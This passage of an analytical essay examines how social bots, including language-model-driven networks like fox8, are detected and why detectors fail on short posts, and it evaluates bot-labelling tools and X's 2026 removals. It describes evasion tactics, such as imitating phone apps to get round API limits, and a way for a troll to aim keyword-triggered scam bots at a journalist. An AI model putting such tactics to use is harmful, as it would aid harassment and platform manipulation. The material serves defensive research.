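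A bot score seems to help people spot bots more than general advice does. In two experiments reported in *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training*, Kenny (2023) asked people to judge 60 Twitter accounts. Those who saw a bot score made better judgements and were less overconfident. A training video helped somewhat less, and a warning about bots had no effect. Participants rarely wanted to share posts from accounts they had labelled as bots, even if they agreed with the posts.

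However, the study used the agreement of three machine-learning programs to estimate which accounts were bots. If the displayed scores came from the same programs, people could appear more accurate just by copying the scores, even where the programs were wrong. The result is therefore good evidence that people use a score, but weaker evidence that they become better at spotting real bots.

Kenny's participants knew that their task was to find bots, whereas someone scrolling through Twitter may not look at the labels. Betzer (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, tested tags like those Twitter put on state media accounts. The tags did not affect whether people believed false claims from these accounts, apparently because few people noticed them. Fact-check labels did reduce belief in the claims. BotSight's coloured flag beside every name may have been easier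 to notice, but people might also have got used to it.

Labels can also change what people do. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *Social Bot Identity Disclosure and User Engagement* that when bots on Twitter disclosed that they were bots, engagement that takes effort fell, but engagement that takes little effort did not. A label might therefore discourage a target from arguing at length with a bot. But the bots in the study openly declared themselves, and people may respond differently to one that has just insulted them.

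Labels may also affect how people see unlabelled accounts. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested labels for AI-generated images in an experiment with 877 Germans. According to Elmas, the labels made marked content seem less authentic and unmarked content nearby seem more authentic. If the same happens with accounts, a bot that an extension misses could seem more human than it would have without the extension.

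These studies measured judgement, belief and engagement, not fear. An insult might be easier to ignore if the reader learns that a program sent it. But labelling a death threat as probably written by a human could make it more frightening, and wrongly labelling it as automated could lead the reader to dismiss a real danger.

### What the tools could do for a target

The tools were most useful for sorting through many replies. A target could use Bot Sentinel's ratings to decide which accounts to mute, block or report, and reviewers said this saved time, according to Firefox-Stats's summary. BotSight could help a target decide which replies were not worth answering. Bot Sentinel's investigation of the Meghan case also gave outsiders a description of the abuse that a single target would struggle to compile.

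Targets had usually read the abuse before a browser extension's label could help them. An extension also couldn't delete a message from Twitter, stop thousands of notifications or reverse a suspension caused by false reports. The target's friends and Twitter's moderators couldn't see its labels unless they used the same tool.

Suspending the attackers' accounts might stop them only temporarily. Bot Sentinel found that Twitter had previously suspended 40 per cent of the 55 main accounts attacking Meghan and Harry, but they were active again. When its researchers used new Twitter accounts to view two of these accounts, Twitter began recommending many others like them. A browser extension could label such accounts but couldn't stop Twitter from recommending them.

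Kats and Sharif pointed out that BotSight and Botometer had few users, and that people unfamiliar with bots were unlikely to adopt them. These people might have needed help most. When asked what platforms should do, 62 per cent of the study's participants wanted them to suspend malicious bots, which a browser extension cannot do, and label harmless ones.

### Dependence on Twitter and the tools of 2026

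Bot Sentinel depended on Twitter's API for its data. In August 2022, Twitter said it would revoke Bot Sentinel's access to the API because the service's tracking broke the API rules. A reviewer on the extension's Chrome page wrote in February 2024 that API restrictions had made the extension less accurate.

Bot Sentinel's developers last updated its Chrome extension in March 2022 and its Firefox extension that November. The Firefox extension's page lists 1,579 users. The extension has permission to read pages on twitter.com but not on x.com, where X now operates, so it probably can't mark accounts there anymore.

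It is less clear whether BotSight still works on X. Norton's *Identify fake Twitter accounts with BotSight* explains how to install it on Chrome, Firefox and the iPhone, but these instructions are not evidence that it still works there.

Two newer extensions, both called X Bot Detector, are designed for the current site. The Chrome Web Store's *X Bot Detector* page for the version by a developer called mobucheeri dates its latest update to May 2026. The Chrome Web Store's *X Bot Detector* page for the Boere Labs version gives June 2026. Both had very few users:

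| Tool | What it estimates | Accuracy given by its makers | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in of 2016 | Whether an account may be a sybil | None in the study's abstract | Unclear |
| BotSight | Chance that an account is a bot | AUC of 0.967 on research datasets | Unclear |
| Bot Sentinel | Resemblance to rule-breaking accounts | None in the extension stores | Firefox version lacks permission for x.com |
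| X Bot Detector (mobucheeri) | Likelihood that an account is a bot | F1 of 0.81 for profiles | Designed for x.com; 30 users |
| X Bot Detector (Boere Labs) | Signs of bots, coordinated replies and AI-written text | None in the extension store | Designed for X; 22 users |

Mobucheeri's extension sends profile information to a server, where a classifier trained on 37,438 accounts scores it. The training data date from 2018 to 2020, so the developer warns that the classifier may not reflect recent bots that use language models. The F1 score of 0.81 doesn't apply to replies, where a harassed person would need the tool most, because X's page shows too little about each person who replies for the classifier to work. For replies, the extension instead flags usernames with many digits or an automatically generated pattern.

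That rule could flag many real people, since 8.8 per cent of the accounts in Elmas's comparison sample had default handles. If the extension flagged all default handles, it would mark about 18 of 200 replies from ordinary users. It also treats every verified account as typical, so it would miss a bot with a verified account.

The Boere Labs extension reads the data that X sends to the browser to display the page. This gives it details such as an account's creation date and the app used to post, without access to the API. It does all its calculations in the browser, so it doesn't reveal to any outside server whose posts the user is reading. However, X could break the extension by changing the format of the page data.

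It also compares the replies to a post with one another, looking for near-identical wording, repeated links and groups of accounts created in the same week. This resembles how investigators found the networks behind the 2017 attacks and the Chinese operation more than scoring each account separately does. It might help a target recognise a pile-on in which no single account looks suspicious. But real people who join a pile-on can also repeat the same insult or link, and the extension's store page gives no figures for how often it mistakes them for bots.

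## The fox8 botnet and the detection of accounts run by language models

The developer of one X Bot Detector extension had good reason to warn that it might miss bots that use language models, because Botometer had already done so. In 2023 two of Botometer's developers found a botnet of over a thousand Twitter accounts that appeared to post text from ChatGPT, and Botometer scored nearly all of them as human. They found the accounts only because the operator had let some of ChatGPT's refusals go out as tweets. The botnet promoted cryptocurrency websites rather than harassing people, but a detector that can't recognise fluent advertising will probably also struggle to recognise harassment written by a language model.

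### Refusals published by mistake

In 2023, ChatGPT usually refused forbidden requests with a stock apology that called it an AI language model. A program that posts whatever ChatGPT returns will post the apology too. Using an idea from two Twitter users, Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched tweets from October 2022 to late April 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

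The phrase alone was poor evidence that a language model ran an account. Yang and Menczer manually checked 100 of the accounts that used it and judged that 76 probably belonged to people quoting or retweeting ChatGPT's answers.

During this check the researchers noticed that some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites: fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of them, and they named this group fox8. The sites posed as news outlets, but they seemed to share a design, ran from the same internet address, took their articles from publishers such as Forbes, and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Someone had registered all three within two days in February 2023.

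A person might quote ChatGPT or share a link to an obscure new website, but few people would do both. The count of 1,140 accounts is probably too low because it leaves out any account in the botnet that never posted a refusal.

### What the accounts did

Most of the accounts were more than seven years old. On average they had 74 followers and had posted about 150 tweets. Most had a biography, which often mentioned cryptocurrency, and many posted selfies that the operator had copied from Instagram and other sites. About a quarter of their posts were original tweets, and the rest were split fairly evenly between replies and retweets.

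Each account followed about 13 others in the botnet, with little variation. In a real community, a few members have many followers and most have few, so the even spread suggests that a program assigned the follows.

The accounts also replied to one another. Yang and Menczer compared them with the 7,972 other accounts that had posted the phrase, since people who discuss AI might also talk among themselves. Within fox8, 0.2 per cent of possible pairs had exchanged a reply, compared with 0.016 per cent in the other group. Much of this twelvefold difference comes from the sizes of the groups. The percentages work out to an average of about 2.3 others in the group that each fox8 account had replied to, compared with about 1.3 for the other accounts. The follows are therefore better evidence of a single operator than the replies.

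The accounts outside the botnet that the fox8 bots retweeted and replied to were mostly about cryptocurrency, as were most of the hashtags the bots used most often. Only about 3 per cent of the bots' tweets linked to the three websites.

Yang and Menczer also sorted the 1,205 tweets in which the accounts had given themselves away:

| What the operator had apparently asked for | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
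| Harmful, hateful or negative content | 980 | 81.3% |
| Something ChatGPT couldn't do, such as browse Twitter | 148 | 12.3% |
| Other forbidden content, such as investment advice | 49 | 4.1% |
| Positive content | 23 | 1.9% |
| Other | 5 | 0.4% |

Yang and Menczer warn against reading the first row as evidence that fox8 was a hate campaign. ChatGPT refuses hostile requests and grants harmless ones, so most of the refusals in a collection will be responses to hostile requests. Each of these refusals also means that ChatGPT didn't write the abusive tweet requested. Yang and Menczer believe that some negative comments did get through, but they don't count them or describe anyone the botnet singled out.

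Accounts in a later network also posted text that revealed they were run by a language model. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 accounts on X that posted over 130,000 replies to real users, mostly about American politics and sport. One account introduced itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. Others added notes explaining how the reply met the operator's instructions, for example that it didn't mention gambling. The accounts posted only replies, which is also how most public abuse reaches its target.

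Menczer later wrote in Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) that the people behind fox8 had been "a bit sloppy". The people behind the network on X were arguably sloppy too. Neither case includes careful operators, which limits what anyone can conclude from the two.

### How the detectors performed

Botometer flagged almost none of the fox8 accounts as bots at a cut-off of 2.5 out of 5. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, on bots that behaved less like people.

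Yang and Menczer then tried two detectors of machine-written text. The first, OpenAI's own classifier, required at least 1,000 characters, several times the length of a typical tweet, so they joined all of an account's tweets into one text. It classified most of these texts as human-written. The second, GPTZero, gave nearly every tweet a score close to zero, including the refusals.

OpenAI's classifier did better when the researchers found a way to submit tweets one at a time and averaged the scores for each account. On a scale from 0 to 100, the bots averaged 57.7 and a comparison group of human accounts averaged 48.6. The best cut-off, 52.7, gave an F1 of 0.84.

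The human scores varied far more than the bots' scores (the standard deviations were 9.7 and 2.6). If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the cut-off catches about 97 per cent of the bots but also wrongly flags about a third of the humans. When the groups are equally large, those rates give a respectable-sounding F1 of 0.84.

A trial on ordinary accounts confirmed the problem. Among 1,986 randomly chosen accounts that tweeted in English, the method flagged 815, or 41 per cent. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious, none of which they could definitely tie to a language model. Many of the flagged people had posted only one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored over 60. OpenAI later withdrew the classifier because it was unreliable.

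### Why a short, fluent post gives little away

Older detectors relied on repetition, certain keywords and a narrow range of sources (Ferrara, 2023, *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*). According to *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, these clues came from the templates and weak software that operators had to use, not from automation itself. A language model can avoid repetition and give the kind of specific answer that Chu and colleagues had counted as a sign of a person.

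Detectors of machine-written text therefore rely on less obvious signs. Many use a language model to measure how predictable each token (a word or part of one) is, given the tokens before it, and average the results. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. A single token provides almost no evidence, since people also write predictable words, so the detector needs enough tokens for a stable average.

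Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how many tokens are enough:

n = (1/ρ) × ((z₀σ₀ + z₁σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))².

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores per token for human and machine text, and σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations. Requiring fewer false positives raises z₀, and requiring fewer misses raises z₁. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, accounts for the partial overlap in information between neighbouring tokens.

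In one of their simulations, the two averages differ by a quarter of a standard deviation and ρ is 0.54. To catch 80 per cent of machine texts with 1 per cent false positives, z₀ is 2.33 and z₁ is 0.84, so the detector needs ((2.33 + 0.84) / 0.25)² / 0.54, or about 298 tokens, whereas an insult may have ten. If better models halve the difference between the averages, the number of tokens needed quadruples.

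Janga and Zhan also tested real detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. They set a separate cut-off for each text length so that about 5 per cent of human texts would be flagged. The last column shows the results of using the 200-token cut-off at every length instead.

| Length in tokens | Machine texts caught by a simple predictability score | Machine texts caught by Binoculars, the best detector tested | Human texts Binoculars flags with the 200-token cut-off |
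|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% | 6.8% |

The simple score was useless on ten-token texts because it flagged slightly fewer machine texts than human ones. A tool tuned on long passages can wrongly flag more than a quarter of the people who write short ones.

Detectors trained on suitable examples do better. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.85 for 25-character passages and 0.99 for 200-character passages. But the passages came from academic writing, which is much more uniform than tweets, and the detectors had been trained on passages of the same kind and length.

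For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had language models imitate thousands of real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then trained detectors to tell the imitations from the users' own messages. On new messages from the same source, the best detector had an AUC of 0.97, where guessing would score 0.50. On single tweets from fox8 and its human comparison group, the best AUC was 0.72, and three detectors that need no training scored between 0.54 and 0.59.

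Averaging over many posts greatly improved detection. With 20 posts per account, one of the trained detectors reached an AUC of about 0.97 on fox8, and with all the available posts it reached 0.99. Twenty short posts, like one long text, give a detector more evidence. This is more useful to a platform, which can see everything an account has posted, than to someone who has just received a threat from an account with no other posts.

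Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by excluding short texts. *Machines in the Crowd?*, a 2025 study of machine-written text on Reddit, examined only posts and comments of at least 250 tokens. This threshold reduces false positives but would also leave out nearly all insults.

### People who write with a model's help

A text detector estimates whether a language model produced a text. Even when it is right, a person may be running the account, because many people use a model to translate their posts or correct their grammar. For example, if a Portuguese speaker has ChatGPT translate an opinion into English, the result may be indistinguishable from a bot's text.

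People who use no AI can also be flagged. Janga and Zhan cite evidence that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers of English. They also cite a 2026 comparison of 13 detectors on over 135,000 pairs of documents. In that comparison, the share of human texts flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, and editing style was one of the things found to distort the results.

Detection is also harder in languages with fewer speakers. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh. At its usual threshold, one classifier wrongly flagged 26.9 per cent of human texts as machine-written when they were shortened to 50 words. Training it partly on shorter texts reduced this to 13.2 per cent. The study recommends that tools show the error rate for a text's length beside each score, which would at least warn users not to rely on the result for a text as short as a tweet.

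### TRACE-Bot

Text alone is weak evidence, so newer detectors combine it with other information. *TRACE-Bot*, from April 2026, is a good example because its designers tested each kind of information separately.

It starts with the account's profile: the username, biography, location, creation date, number of followers, and settings such as language and privacy.

The detector then encodes an account's behaviour as a string of letters in tweet order, with O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply. It compresses this string as one would a computer file. A string like OPROPROPR, which only repeats OPR, shrinks more than an irregular one. The detector records the compressed length and how much the string shrank.

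Finally, TRACE-Bot runs two existing detectors of machine-written text, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, on every tweet. It then summarizes each detector's scores for the account, including the average, the highest, the lowest and the share above a cut-off.

TRACE-Bot processes this material in two channels. In the first, GPT-2, an early language model, turns the words of the profile into a list of numbers that represents their meaning and style. In the second, a small neural network turns the numerical data, including the compression results and the text scores, into another list. TRACE-Bot joins the two lists, and a final network calculates how likely the account is to be a bot. Because the tweets enter only through their scores and labels, the profile is the only text whose meaning TRACE-Bot considers.

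The designers trained and tested it on Fox8-23, which pairs the 1,140 fox8 bots with 1,140 human accounts from older collections, and separately on BotSim-24, which has 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 human accounts. They compared it with 11 published methods, of which CACL, a graph neural network, came closest. The table gives the share of test accounts that each version classified correctly:

| Information used | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
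|---|---|---|
| Everything (full TRACE-Bot) | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| CACL | 98.0% | 97.0% |

TRACE-Bot correctly classified only two more accounts than CACL in the Fox8-23 test, 449 against 447. The test used 456 accounts, a fifth of the dataset.

The more important result is in the second row, where the profile alone did as well as the full detector on Fox8-23 and slightly better on BotSim-24. Adding the signs of machine-written text, which were supposed to be the main advance, therefore didn't improve detection. The designers' own figures don't support the benefit they emphasise from combining all three inputs.

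One likely reason is that a single operator ran all the bots in Fox8-23, so the bots in the test resembled those in training. The designers' example of a correct detection is an account called "BTC Hope" with a biography full of cryptocurrency terms. A classifier could score well just by learning that vocabulary, as one could on Cresci-2017 by looking for the word "earthquake". It might then flag real cryptocurrency enthusiasts. The designers didn't try training on one of the two collections and testing on the other, which would have helped to settle this.

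Even at the published error rates, a detector would mistake many people for bots on a real platform. On Fox8-23, TRACE-Bot found 225 of the 228 test bots and wrongly flagged 4 of the 228 humans. If it did equally well among 100,000 accounts of which 1 per cent were bots, it would flag about 990 bots and 1,740 people.

### Bots of 2023 and bots of 2026

Trokhymovych and colleagues argue that fox8 is now an easy test because its text came from an early version of ChatGPT and because researchers caught the bots through posts in which they exposed themselves. Their experiment suggests that detection depends heavily on which model wrote the text. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.73 on messages from a small language model but only 0.61 on messages from one about 30 times as large, and the leading models of late 2026 are stronger than either.

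Newer bots may also behave differently from the fox8 accounts. Yang and Menczer suspected that a simple random rule decided when a fox8 account tweeted, replied or retweeted, and that ChatGPT only supplied the words. In the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns of 2026, AI agents also opened the accounts and coordinated them. A detector trained on accounts that follow a fixed rule may not recognise accounts where an AI agent decides when to reply.

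BotSim-24 is newer, but nobody has shown that its simulated bots resemble real ones. *TeleTwin* (2026) reports that detectors trained on older collections lost accuracy on BotSim's bots. This shows that the simulated bots differ from the old ones, but not that they resemble new ones. The obvious remedy is a new collection from X, but researchers lost free access to its data soon after Yang and Menczer finished collecting theirs.

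### Account history

If text is a weak clue, a detector can use an account's history, which takes time to build up. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* compared the two approaches on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43 per cent of them bots. A history classifier, which used 24 facts such as account age, follower counts and the form of the username, had an AUC of 0.977. A text classifier, which used the biography and a sample tweet, had an AUC of 0.830. Using both history and text raised the AUC only to 0.981. When the researcher rewrote the bots' tweets to look more human, the text classifier got worse but the history classifier was unaffected.

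This advantage is real but smaller than the collection suggests. Twitter had verified 46 per cent of the human accounts, and a typical human account had nearly 10,000 followers. The classifier was partly separating well-known people from bots, which is much easier than separating ordinary users from bots.

Account age would also have been misleading for fox8. In the 2,432-account collection, bot accounts were on average about 3.8 years old and human accounts about 6.6, but most fox8 accounts were more than seven years old.

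This kind of evidence is most likely to count against newcomers and people who mainly read, because they have few followers, few posts and often an unfinished profile. Someone who closed an account to escape harassment and opened another may look the same, and a filter that hides new accounts would silence that person along with some of the attackers.

### Timing

Posting times can show that an account is automated, regardless of what it posts. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) used them on a network of AI agents to find agents that a single operator was running as puppets. One test flagged 98,504 of 174,458 agents for making three or more posts in a row less than a second apart, which nobody could do by hand. Another flagged only 27, for posting in the same thread as part of a group of more than ten agents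 within five seconds. The researchers inspected 200 agents that had failed at least one of their four tests and judged that 94 per cent were puppets.

On X, such bursts would be strong evidence of software but not of a false identity. A shop that schedules three announcements for nine o'clock produces a burst, and a person's phone may do the same when it reconnects and sends several saved posts. Less extreme patterns are even weaker evidence. An account active all night may belong to a nurse on night shifts, and one active around the clock may belong to a team.

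Detection by timing also requires a fair number of posts. Julia Angwin's attacker used a new account each day, so no single account had a pattern of posting times to analyse.

### Coordination

Yang and Menczer suggested that one way to detect fox8 was to look for coordination, because its accounts linked to the same sites, used the same hashtags and interacted with one another. They warned that this might not work on other language-model bots. The method assumes, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains, that real users normally show some individuality online, so a group that shows none may have a common controller.

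But people who have never met also act alike. They share the same breaking news, follow the same trends and are awake at the same hours. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, therefore ask how surprising a pair's behaviour would be if the two accounts were independent. For each item that both accounts acted on, such as a link or a hashtag, they measure the average time between the two accounts' actions. They then shuffle the times at random 100 times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as short as the real one. If this happens *r* times,

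p = (r + 1) / 101,

so a pair that is closer together than in every shuffle gets a *p* of about 0.01. They combine the results for all the items the pair shares.

The answer depends heavily on how one shuffles the times. One method keeps each account's usual hours, so two people who both tweet at lunchtime don't look suspicious, but people who all react to a post as soon as it appears still look coordinated. Another draws the times from everyone who acted on the same item, which allows for the rush after a post goes viral.

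Iannucci and colleagues also calculated how large a group must be before anyone can find it. They give each pair the score −log *p* − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. If *k* of *n* accounts are coordinated, an exhaustive search will reliably reveal that such a group exists when the average score within it exceeds

2 × √(log(n/k) / (k − 1)).

The formula is exact only for very large populations, so these figures are approximate. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs an average score of 0.43 and a group of 10 needs 1.75, about four times as much. Searching every possible group is also impractical at this scale, and faster methods need a stronger signal or a larger group. So a handful of accounts that harass one journalist is much harder to find than a thousand that promote a coin. Searching only the replies to that journalist helps, because among 200 accounts a group of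 10 needs a score of 1.15.

In tests on 26 known influence operations, the approach matched the official labels better than earlier methods had. The tests also showed that a search almost always turns up some unusually tightly connected group, even when that group is not the operation, so a dense cluster on a network diagram does not by itself prove that the accounts in it belong to an operation.

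Language models remove one traditional sign of coordination, identical wording. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes AI personas that no longer copy and paste, and recommends looking for statistically unlikely agreement. Other signs of coordination may remain. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) reports that language-model agents acting on their own reproduce coordination patterns similar to those in real campaigns.

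However, unlikely agreement between accounts is hard to tell from ordinary solidarity. Fans and campaigners often coordinate without deceiving anyone, for example by agreeing on a hashtag and a time to post it. When a journalist is attacked, supporters may post similar messages within minutes of each other, and a detector could mistake them for part of the attack.

Combining several kinds of evidence reduces mistakes only if each kind misclassifies different people, and often they misclassify the same ones. Someone who has recently fled a war and joined X may have a new account with few followers, translate every post with a chatbot, and share the same news from home as thousands of compatriots within the same hour. The account's history, text and apparent coordination with others would all suggest a bot. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts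 automatically, and that a person should review each case before a platform punishes the user.

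## Reply bots on X: the TBTrackerX trap and the removals of 2026

Trokhymovych and colleagues wanted a person to review each account before a platform punishes its user. Social Media Today reported that in April 2026 X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, or about 300,000 a day, which is far too many for a person to review each one. The rate doesn't show how many suspensions were mistakes or how many bots X missed. But outsiders can test part of X's work by collecting bots themselves and seeing which ones X removes. Akhtar, Masood and colleagues did this in *TBTrackerX* with bots that reply to strangers, and much public abuse also comes in replies from strangers.

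### A trap for bots that answer keywords

The team presented its study of "trigger bots" in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference. These programs watch X for certain words and reply to whoever uses them. Someone who mentions MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, may soon get replies from several accounts that pose as helpful strangers and recommend a scammer's "support" email address.

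The researchers began with 30 keywords from earlier reports, found that 19 still attracted bots, and kept 10. From 1 to 30 March 2024, they had a single account post every 12 hours. Each post put one keyword into a plain sentence such as "I need help with my metamask account", followed by the time in seconds since 1970 so that no two posts were identical. The account never answered anyone. Twelve hours after each post, a program collected the replies, along with each sender's profile, followers and 100 most recent replies to other people.

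The trap caught 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts:

| Keywords | What the accounts offered | Accounts | Suspended by end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| metamask, trustwallet, hacked | Fake technical support | 1,201 | 67% |
| IPTV, shrooms | Unlicensed television, illegal drugs | 724 | 57% |
| cashapp, sugar daddy | Gifts of money that never come | 504 | 65% |
| logo, graphic designer, essay | Design work, essay writing | 247 | 13% |

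The rows add up to slightly more than 2,647, presumably because a few accounts answered several kinds of keyword. In their recent replies, these accounts had also approached more than 84,000 other users.

Three people with experience of security or social media research then judged whether each account that was still active was a bot or a human. They looked for repeated phrases, shared templates and regular posting times, and classified 96 per cent as bots. This is decent evidence that the trap caught mostly programs, although a worker who pastes the same sentence all day would show the same signs. For the suspended accounts, the researchers relied partly on X's decision to suspend them.

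The keyword an account had replied to determined whether it was labelled "malicious" or "benign". This method is crude, since the benign group includes services that complete students' assignments. The group also showed signs of including real people. One account asked what the long number in the post meant, and others lost interest once they noticed that the account that had posted it wasn't genuine.

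### Telling scammers from freelancers

Akhtar and colleagues compared 15 methods of separating the malicious accounts from the benign ones. These are some of the results:

| Method | Information used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Profile, device, contact method, text of a reply | 0.88 |
| Phi-4, a language model shown a few examples | The same, described in words | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa, an older language model | Text of a reply | 0.82 |
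| BotHunter | Profile | 0.82 |
| Botometer Lite | Profile | 0.75 |
| Swatting | Fixed limits on a few features | 0.49 |

XGBoost, which performed best, is a fairly simple method that builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before.

The F1 here is the average of two scores, one for the malicious accounts and one for the benign ones. About nine in ten of the accounts were malicious, so a program that labelled every account malicious would score 0.95 on the malicious group but zero on the benign one, for an average of 0.48, and Swatting barely beat that. XGBoost's published scores are roughly what a detector would get if it caught 98 per cent of the malicious accounts but also labelled a quarter of the benign ones malicious.

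This comparison included only accounts that the trap had caught, and no ordinary users, so the F1 of 0.88 measures how well XGBoost tells scammers from freelancers, not bots from people. Some of that is easy because the scammers write about wallets and the freelancers about logos. The F1 was still 0.85 without the text of the replies, but fell to 0.67 when the researchers also removed the device and the contact method. Scammers posing as support staff usually gave an email address, while freelancers linked to their portfolios. Someone who sends insults has no reason to give contact details, so a detector of abusive bots could not use this clue.

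The detector also did badly on kinds of scam it hadn't seen. When trained only on the false gift-givers and the benign accounts, it found just 24 per cent of the fake support accounts. When the researchers added about 60 fake support accounts to the training data, 5 per cent of the total, it found 93 per cent of that type. A detector trained on scams would probably miss abusive bots at first, but might not need a huge collection of examples to improve.

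### What the trap misses

A trap like this finds only bots that react to the words its owner chose, so it misses bots that pick their victims by name and those that only like and retweet. Some bots that did react also escaped, because 19 accounts disappeared before the program collected their details. Akhtar and colleagues regard their count as a minimum, and it comes from one account in one month of 2024.

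Within those limits, the trap gives an independent estimate of what share of reply bots X catches. By the end of December 2024, X had suspended about 64 per cent of the malicious accounts, and 640 were still active. X had had at least nine months to suspend them, which is enough time for a scam bot to find many victims.

X also suspended 31 of the 247 benign accounts, not necessarily by mistake. Under X's current developer guidelines, automatic replies to everyone who uses a keyword count as unsolicited, so even a freelancer's polite bot breaks the rules.

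Most of the surviving malicious accounts had become inactive by August 2024, and many of the fake support accounts had lost followers. The researchers interpret this as evasion, with the operators disconnecting their bots from the fake followers that might expose them. They may be right, but the follower counts would also have fallen if X had suspended the fake followers.

People can also use trigger bots against someone else. Akhtar and colleagues warn users against putting the keywords in replies, because the bots they attract could swamp another person's account. About 40 per cent of the replies from fake support accounts were answers to other replies, so a troll might only have to write "metamask" and "hacked" under a journalist's post. The journalist would then get a smaller version of the flood of notifications that Ben Nimmo received in 2017, and the troll would not have to own or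 rent any bots.

### Could a trap find harassers?

A decoy account could catch programs that send abuse to anyone who uses a certain word. Nimmo did something similar when he posted the words "bot attack" and watched the retweets arrive. Because the decoy isn't a person, the abuse would hurt nobody when it arrived, and software could store it unread. Researchers would have to read some of it later to label the accounts, but they could read a little at a time and wouldn't be its target. The most useful evidence would be each account's recent replies to other people, which would show whether it had also abused real users.

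Bait is harder to choose for abusive bots than for scam bots. TBTrackerX could use dull requests for help because scammers want customers, but abuse is more often a response to an opinion or to the sort of person the writer seems to be. A decoy posing as a Muslim politician or a feminist journalist would attract human trolls as well as bots, and the researchers would be deceiving real people, as the University of Zurich team did on Reddit.

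A better bait might put a provocative word in an inoffensive sentence, such as "The word vaccine has seven letters". A crude program would reply with its stock insult, while most people would scroll past. A bot run by a language model might not reply either, since the model can distinguish such a sentence from an opinion.

A decoy would not have caught whoever sent Julia Angwin two insults every morning, because that sender was targeting her specifically. Beskow and Carley made the same point about decoys in general. To study such attacks, researchers could ask people who already receive abuse for permission to collect the replies they get. This would not expose them to any additional abuse, and a program could set aside the worst messages before they see them. This method would find fewer bots than a trap, but those bots would have targeted real people.

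### X closes the front door

X tried to stop automated replies several times before the removals of July 2026. In October 2025 it said it had removed 1.7 million bots that posted reply spam, according to Social Media Today. In January 2026 it cut off apps that paid people to post. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed those apps for a tremendous amount of "AI slop & reply spam", ForkLog reported.

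On 23 February X restricted replies through its API. A program can now reply to a post only if the author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. The limit applies to the self-service tiers but not to large corporate customers. Bier called this closing "the front door", according to PiunikaWeb's *x api blocks automated spam replies* (2026).

The change helps against harassment because it stops the cheapest kind of insult bot from replying to strangers. It probably wouldn't have stopped the bots in the TBTrackerX trap. About 98 per cent of the malicious accounts' posts were labelled as coming from Twitter's own Android or iPhone app, which suggests that the operators used phones, or software that imitated phones, instead of the official API. X also forbids this kind of automation, but that rule is harder to enforce than a limit built into the API.

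### The 42,000 accounts

In July 2026 Bier announced that X had found and removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate their replies. He said that using AI "to programmatically engage with users without a human in the loop" went against X's mission, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

Most of the accounts posted what Bier called "thought-leadership slop" about artificial intelligence rather than harassing anyone. Their operators hoped to attract enough followers for AI companies to pay them for promotion. Bier added that 99.99 per cent of spam on X had an economic motive, but gave no data. Even if the figure is right, a handful of abusive bots among millions of commercial ones could still make a few people's lives miserable.

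The total of 42,000 accounts is also small for X, which would have suspended that many in under three and a half hours at April's rate of 208 a minute.

It is unclear how much a person must do to count as being "in the loop". The Zurich researchers read every comment before it appeared on Reddit, so their accounts might have passed this test. Someone who approves 500 generated replies an hour without reading them might pass too. In an earlier announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, Bier used a stricter test. He said X would probably suspend an account, and any linked to it, if "a human is not tapping on the screen". Taken literally, that would also cover a disabled person who posts by voice, though X presumably didn't mean this. Neither test concerns what the account posts, so a person who types every insult by hand passes both.

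Bier disclosed little about how X had found the accounts. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collected the posts, which mostly concern speed. According to the posts, X now responded to a new kind of spam within 12 to 18 hours, whereas the old Twitter had taken months. X had also blocked spammers who wrote replies with Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous method.

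That spammer is a good reason for X to keep its methods secret, but X could still publish the number of suspensions it later reversed and the results of any manual checks, because neither would help anyone avoid detection.

### The 200,000 accounts, and the 200

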